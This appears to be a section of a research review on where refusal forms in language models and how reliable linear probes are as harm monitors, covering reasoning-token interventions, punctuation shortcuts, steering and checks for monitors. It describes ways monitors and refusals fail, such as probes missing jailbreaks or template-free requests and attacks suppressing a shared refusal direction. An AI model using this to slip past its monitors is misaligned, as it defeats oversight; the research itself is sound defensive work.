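Many accounts of ordinary chat models place the refusal decision at the boundary between request and reply. Resampling the reasoning is a strict test of that claim because every sample starts from the same prompt and so has identical activations at every prompt position. If one sample ends in refusal and another in compliance, the prompt's activations can't have determined the outcome.

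Yamaguchi and colleagues found requests of this kind. For one about identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama model wrote five different chains of thought, and the team sampled ten answers after each. All ten answers were refusals after three of the chains and fully compliant after the other two, so the choice came after the boundary and before the answer.

The team picked these requests for their high variance. Across the whole collection, fixing the reasoning cut the average spread in harmfulness scores by about half in the two DeepSeek models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. But the spread in GPT-OSS-20B was only 0.045 to begin with, on a scale from 0 to 1. For most requests, that model reached much the same outcome whatever reasoning it wrote, so the prompt may largely determine those outcomes even though the refusal appears only later.

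#### The first words of the reasoning

In the DeepSeek models, the choice can come very soon after the boundary. When asked to create a hoax website, the Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.60 if its reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to create" followed by the task, and zero if it opened by saying that "the user is asking me to create" it. The same two openings gave 1.00 and zero in the Qwen model. In most of the published examples, openings that mention someone else making the request lead to refusal, while those that present the task as the model's own often lead to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the likely outcome changed more gradually over the course of the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate reasoning may learn its form without its full function, but the models also differ in size.

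Yang and colleagues intervened at the first token of the DeepSeek Llama model's reasoning. Forcing that token to be a safety-related one, such as "Safety", cut harmful compliance on a test set from 37.4% to 4.5%. Adding a refusal direction at only that position cut it to 7.4%. Few steering experiments limit the vector to a single position, and the result shows that a change just after the template can redirect the rest of the output.

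Their explanation for the model's unsafe answers is weaker. They measured a sharp fall in the refusal signal at the first generated token, compared with a chat model from the same family. But the reasoning model usually begins with "Okay" or "Alright" even when it goes on to refuse, so part of the fall probably reflects the different opening word. Comparing the signal between refusals and compliant answers whose reasoning starts with the same word would remove that problem.

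#### Early tendencies that reasoning can amplify

A decision that appears in the written reasoning may have begun as a tendency in the model's activations at the prompt. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search function. A probe just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice well, and its prediction matched that of a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

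They then steered Qwen3-4B with a vector from that early position. On one benchmark, in cases where the model normally wouldn't call a tool, the vector made it call one 62% of the time when it reasoned first, but only 29% when it didn't. The reasoning often justified the new choice. The higher rate with reasoning matches the increase from 70% to 94% in the refusal experiment, and suggests that free reasoning can amplify steering as well as resist it. But they kept applying the vector while the model wrote, so these changes don't prove that the early activation determined the choice. Tool use also lacks the special training that refusal receives.

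Training a model to reason can change the refusal mechanism. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used several methods to train three base models to refuse. Two methods used the same prompts, but only one included reasoning that justified the safety decision. In all three models, the refusal direction learned with reasoning was distinct from those produced by the other methods. In Llama and Qwen, it also grew gradually across the layers, while the others peaked in the middle. Findings about the boundary in chat models therefore need retesting in models trained to reason.

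#### A second template region

Reasoning models have a second boundary at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues trained a probe for refusal and applied it at every token. In several poorly protected models, the probe's output stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at these closing tokens, just before a harmful answer. Better protected models showed little or no drop.

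The probe used last-layer activations, so a low reading may only show that the model is about to begin a helpful answer. Intervening on attention heads gives stronger evidence. The team found a small set of heads that lowered the reading, and disabling about 3% of heads brought the success rate of harmful requests below 10%. The heads seem to suppress refusal, but the team disabled them at every token, so the result doesn't show that they do so at the closing tokens.

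If refusal in these models forms at template positions, it could form before the reasoning, after it, or partly at each. Patching can distinguish these cases if the experimenter holds the request and the reasoning fixed and replaces the activations at only one of the two template regions with those from a run with the opposite outcome. If the answer depends on the closing tokens, patching them should change it even though the text stays the same. Patching the opening tokens should then matter mainly when the model is free to write new reasoning.

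## What a probe on residual activations can and cannot show

Running a probe takes much less compute than a patching or steering experiment, and once trained, a probe can run on every request a deployed model receives. Developers therefore also use probes as monitors, which raise an alarm when the probe's output passes a threshold. In both research and monitoring, the evidence is often a single accuracy figure, and people infer more from it than it supports.

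### Four claims behind one accuracy figure

Suppose a probe at the prompt-end position separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Someone could cite that result for any of four claims.

| Claim | How an accurate probe can mislead | Test that the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information about harm is present | The probe detects a surface cue, such as punctuation | Reading activations for new prompts that lack the cue |
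| It is present at this position in particular | Other positions hold it too, perhaps along other directions | Separate probes at several positions |
| The model uses it | Later layers ignore it | Patching or steering that changes the model's behaviour |
| It decides whether the model refuses | It is one influence among several | Patching or steering at chosen positions, in both directions, with and without the template |

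A monitor such as the latent guard needs only the first claim to be true. An account of where refusal forms needs the fourth.

A probe can find different directions at different positions, which weakens the second claim. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared two harm directions in four small chat models. One came from activations at the last template token, and the other from the highest value of each activation dimension across the request's tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73° apart.

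Each probe still worked on the other's activations, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Removing the template direction and fitting a new probe lowered the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 at the template token, but changed it by at most 0.02 at the request's tokens. A probe therefore finds a direction that works for one way of reading the activations. As Llorente-Saguer notes, this doesn't identify the feature the model computes with.

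### When the last token passes for harm

The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the request, so it can end up measuring which token that is. To find out, an experimenter can group the prompts by their last token and calculate eta squared, the share of the variance in the readings that lies between the groups:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g\,(\bar s_g-\bar s)^2}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

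Here $s_i$ is the projection of prompt $i$ onto the direction, $\bar s$ is the mean over all prompts, and $\bar s_g$ is the mean over the $n_g$ prompts that end in token $g$. A value of 1 means the final token completely determines the projection.

In an invented example, three prompts that end in a full stop have projections of 4, 5 and 6, and three that end in a question mark have projections of 1, 2 and 3. The group means are 5 and 2 and the overall mean is 3.5, so the between-group sum of squares is $6\times1.5^2=13.5$. The total sum of squares is 17.5, so eta squared, the share of the variance in the projections that punctuation accounts for, is $13.5/17.5\approx0.77$.

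Such a direction can score well without any information about harm. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful prompts end in a full stop and 80 of 100 harmless ones end in a question mark, with the same spread of projections as before. A threshold of 3.5 then flags every prompt that ends in a full stop and classifies 160 of the 200 correctly. If both counts are 99 instead of 80, accuracy rises to 99%. On a test set where harmful and harmless prompts have the same mix of endings, it falls to 50%.

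#### The result across 75 pretraining runs

A control in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* provides a more extreme case in real models. The team gave the same safety training to one-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 data sets. In 21 of the 25 data sets, harm readings for the same prompts had a correlation of about 0.99 between models from separate runs, after a correction for measurement noise.

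In 71 of the 75 runs, the token that ended the request explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the readings, so the readings are weaker evidence for a shared representation of harm than they appear. In the other four runs, that token explained only 3% to 5%, and the team doesn't know what the direction measures there.

A possible cause is how the prompts used to find the direction ended. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A rule that labeled instructions harmful if they ended in a word and harmless otherwise would therefore classify more than 80% of all the instructions correctly.

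The remedy is to *centre* the projections by subtracting from each one the mean for prompts with the same last token. In the invented example, both groups become −1, 0 and 1, so the last token no longer predicts the projection. In the real models, centring lowered the harm direction's correlation between separate runs from about 0.99 to 0.74, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for the refusal direction. Some agreement about the prompts remains, but the harm direction no longer stands out.

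Centring can also remove information about harm. If several requests end in the word "bomb", their shared mean partly reflects how harmful they are, and centring subtracts it. The main prompt set in this study contains only harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, so even a good measure of harm might vary little across it, and the ending could then more easily account for most of the variation.

This problem also affects the refusal direction, but less. At layer 13 and the last template token, the request's ending explained 19% to 57% of the variance. Attention must have carried that information there from the request. When a prompt's refusal reading differed between two models from separate runs, the difference still helped predict which model was more likely to refuse, and centring hardly affected this link.

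These findings weaken the case for treating a high reading at the instruction-end position as a judgement of harm. They matter less for Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test. In that test, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether a cake request could cause harm, which would be unlikely if the direction encoded only information about punctuation.

#### The same cue with the opposite sign

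In Llorente-Saguer's data, every harmful prompt from AdvBench ended in punctuation, while only 0.1% of the harmless prompts from Alpaca did. A classifier given only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the final punctuation from every prompt before fitting any direction.

The 75-run study also drew on AdvBench and Alpaca, but its harmful instructions mostly ended in words. The two studies probably used different versions of the data or prepared it differently. A probe that depended on endings in one version would be systematically wrong on the other, so anyone training a probe should inspect the prompt files rather than rely on the benchmark's name.

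### Accuracy that disappears on new prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how far harm probes depend on surface cues in general. They trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with classifiers trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca.

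| Test prompts | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Unseen prompts from the two training sources | 99.5% |
| Harmless prompts from Dolly | 86.0% |
| Harmful prompts from AdvBench | 41.7% |
| Harmful prompts from HarmBench | 29.0% |

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on prompts from the training sources, with accuracy between 84% and 100% and mostly above 95%. A probe's high score on those prompts is therefore not evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

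In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca correctly classified only 20.6% of these rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless prompts, the figure rose to 96.0%. They conclude that the probes learned typical phrasings of harmful requests as well as trigger words. The probes also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, which contain trigger words.

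The models themselves did much better when asked whether a prompt was safe. Llama classified over 99% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. But that test didn't include the rewritten prompts, so the comparison leaves out the hardest cases.

#### An untrained model as a control

A model with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing about harm. Maruyama and Pace tracked a direction for each of seven kinds of harm across 39 training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Even close to the random starting point, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with a very high AUROC. This is probably because different words have different embeddings, which a linear classifier can separate even before the language model is trained.

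Rewording the test prompts lowered the early scores for some kinds of harm from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The early scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so the rewording must have left some cue in the prompts. The results were most sensible on the prompts that Wang and colleagues had rewritten without changing their structure, where the untrained model scored near chance and the score tended to rise with training.

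The suspiciously high early scores returned on the rephrased versions of those prompts. Maruyama and Pace think that rephrasing only the harmless prompts introduced a new difference in style. Part of the recovery to 96.0% is therefore in doubt, because a probe could have recognised GPT-4o's phrasing.

#### A failed threshold and a failed direction

Llorente-Saguer's results seem to contradict this pessimistic view. Directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca separated HarmBench prompts from Alpaca prompts with an average AUROC of 0.961, and from the harmless XSTest questions with an average of 0.979.

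The two studies differ in models and methods, but their different measures may explain much of the gap. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. Such accuracy can fall sharply when all the readings shift by a similar amount, even if harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one data set didn't transfer to another.

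A new threshold doesn't solve every problem, though. The probes in that study clearly beat word cues on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of their advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Information that the model does not use

Even a probe that does detect harm may rely on information that later layers don't use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this kind of gap with a truthfulness probe on Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations into more interpretable features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

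Statistical significance also doesn't show that a direction affects behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions linked to capitulation, in which a model gives in and changes its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, clearly better than chance, had no effect on behaviour, and neither did removing one with a score of 0.710. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish how high a score must be to be useful, but the results suggest that a weak probe can detect a real signal that has no effect on behaviour.

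Equally accurate probes can differ in how much their directions influence the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares two equally accurate probes for "I don't know" refusals, one fitted before a normalisation step and the other after it. Pushing the model along the first probe's direction had half the effect of pushing it along the second's.

A probe can detect harmful prompts even in a model that rarely refuses, such as the programming model Codestral-Mamba-7B. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts in this model with an AUROC of 1.00, but strengthening the refusal direction never produced a refusal. The output stayed the same at low strengths and became incoherent at higher ones. The activations contained information about harm, but the model had learned little refusal behaviour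 for it to trigger.

Llorente-Saguer measured harm detection in public versions of chat models whose weights other people had edited to remove the refusal direction. Detection at the request's tokens stayed within 0.003 of its level in the unedited models. In Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the harmfulness reading also outlasted refusal.

A failed steering test also needs careful interpretation, because the behaviour may be too complex for one added vector to change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found decodable signs of errors on medical questions, but steering didn't correct the answers. In a control test, though, the same method produced refusals, changing five of 50 answers. The paper's explanation is that refusal can depend on the first word of a reply, whereas a correct medical answer needs sound reasoning over many words.

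#### Use without full control

A direction can affect refusal without fully deciding it. In the 75-run study, the team also steered one model along its refusal direction, from the last template token through the whole reply. Without steering, 48% of responses to jailbreak prompts weren't refusals. Lowering the projection by two standard deviations increased that share to 74%, and raising the projection by the same amount reduced the share to 21%.

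The team then set one model's projection for each prompt to the standardised value from a second, separately pretrained model. The two models then failed on more similar sets of prompts, closing about half of the gap to the similarity between two copies of the same pretrained model. When the team assigned the copied values to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike.

One number per prompt accounts for about half of this difference in behaviour, which is a large share, but other influences may also matter. Because the team also edited the reply tokens, the experiment doesn't show that the decision is made at the end of the template.

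### Steering where a readout finds nothing

A failed readout does not prove that the information is absent or irrelevant. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's opposite, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. None of the tasks involved refusal.

Nadaf worded the question for each task in eight ways. To make a steering vector, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on bare questions from the average on prompts with worked examples. Each vector was then tested on the seven other wordings, which gives $8\times7\times12\times6=4{,}032$ transfers. For tasks where steering worked, it usually worked about as well on a new wording. On the Llama base model, the success rate for opposites was 74% on both the original and new wordings, but the rate for English-to-Spanish translation fell from 83%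 to 66% on new wordings.

Nadaf compared steering with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer and lists the words that layer already makes most likely. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training, so it can't pick up cues from a training set. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a similar readout to measure how strongly a layer supports refusal, and a separate probe to measure whether the layer distinguishes harmful requests.

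In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the answer didn't show up in the logit lens at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. For capital cities on the Llama base model, adding a vector in an early layer produced the right answer 88% of the time. On unsteered runs, the answer was among the logit lens's top ten words in at most 5.6% of cases.

A more flexible probe, a small neural network, recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations but found nothing in the other five. As a control, Nadaf also trained each network on shuffled answers. When the task was to name an object's colour, the probes put the right colour in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but networks trained on shuffled answers did at least as well. With so few colours to choose from, a probe can score highly by listing the common ones. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible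 probe can also exploit noise in representations that don't contain the information.

Scoring partly explains the gap between steering and reading. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few new words, while the logit lens had to find the answer's first token straight away. A more basic reason is that a vector can specify the task and leave later layers to find the answer. Nadaf favours this explanation because the vectors rarely pointed towards the answer words.

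If refusal works similarly, an early activation could cause it without resembling "I cannot" or any other refusal phrase. A failed probe at the request's tokens would then be weak evidence against a position-general decision, and settling the question would require intervening on the activations at those tokens.

### Five checks and what failure means for a monitor

All five checks should use prompts from sources outside the training data and measure how many harmful requests the probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful requests when few false alarms are allowed. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, the safety classifier ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless ones.

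#### Matched endings

The first check is to give harmful and harmless prompts the same final tokens, calculate eta squared, and compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words. Stripping punctuation is a good start, but the last words may still differ between the two groups, so pairs that share a final word are better.

If accuracy falls to near chance, the monitor is detecting how people end their sentences. Its alarms would change when a user leaves out a full stop, and moving the threshold can't fix that, so the developer has to retrain the probe on matched prompts. Centring is possible in a running system, but it needs a reliable mean for every final token, including rare ones.

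#### Several templates

A probe can detect the format of a prompt instead of the property it is meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested probes meant to detect when a model is being evaluated. A standard probe misclassified 94.5% of ordinary prompts as evaluations when they were put into a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. Training on pairs in which format and context varied independently cut the error to 7.2%.

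The experimenter should train a refusal probe on some chat templates and system prompts and test it on others, with harmful and harmless requests in every format. If the probe fails on the new formats, the error rate of a monitor built on it applies only to the format in which the developer measured it. A new system prompt could then change how many harmful requests get through without the developer noticing.

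Input length can cause the same problem as format. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probe designs performed poorly on inputs much longer than those in training. The researchers needed both new designs and more varied training data before Google used such probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

#### Transfer across positions

An experimenter can apply a probe trained at one token position to other positions, and also train a new probe at each. If the old probe fails at a position and the new one succeeds, the information is present there along a different direction. If both fail, it may still be present in a form that neither can detect. Position can matter for other properties too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a lie detector improved markedly when it used activations at the end-of-turn token instead of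 the statement's last token.

Leong and colleagues' template probes also worked on reply tokens, but Zhang and colleagues got better readings from inserted headers than from the last generated token. A probe that works at one position may therefore not work at another.

If a probe doesn't work at other token positions, a monitor that uses it has to read the position it was built for and may miss harm that shows up elsewhere. *Before the Last Token* (2026) found that final-token probes caught most plain harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks, even though earlier tokens in the same prompts often had high readings. Raising an alarm whenever any token has a high reading doesn't solve this, because tokens in safe prompts can have high readings too.

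#### A test with the template removed

Llorente-Saguer compared last-token probes on four small chat models with and without the chat template. Without the template, the average AUROC was only slightly lower (0.972 versus 0.993), but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes detected 69% of harmful prompts instead of 91%.

Removing the template tokens after the request also changes which token the probe reads, from the last token of the template to the last token of the request. A difference in the probe's results could come from either change. Probing the request's last token in both cases doesn't separate them, because causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting its activations, so the results will be the same with or without those template tokens.

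A monitor that fails this check can miss harmful requests that reach the model without its chat template. If the model also refuses less often without the template, both safeguards are weaker on the same requests. A monitor that passes is especially useful in that case, because it can still flag harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

#### A causal test

The last check is to steer the model along the probe's direction at the position in question, with the same controls as any other steering experiment. If this changes refusals and steering along random directions does not, the model can use the information the probe reads.

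Failing this check is much less serious for a monitor than failing the others. A monitor needs to detect harmful requests, and it can do that with information the model doesn't use. But a monitor that fails this check can't be used to predict whether the model will refuse.

If a monitor reads the same direction that the model relies on to refuse, an attack that suppresses this direction will both stop the refusal and keep the monitor from flagging the request. A developer who wants the monitor as a second line of defence should therefore test it on harmful requests that the model answered.
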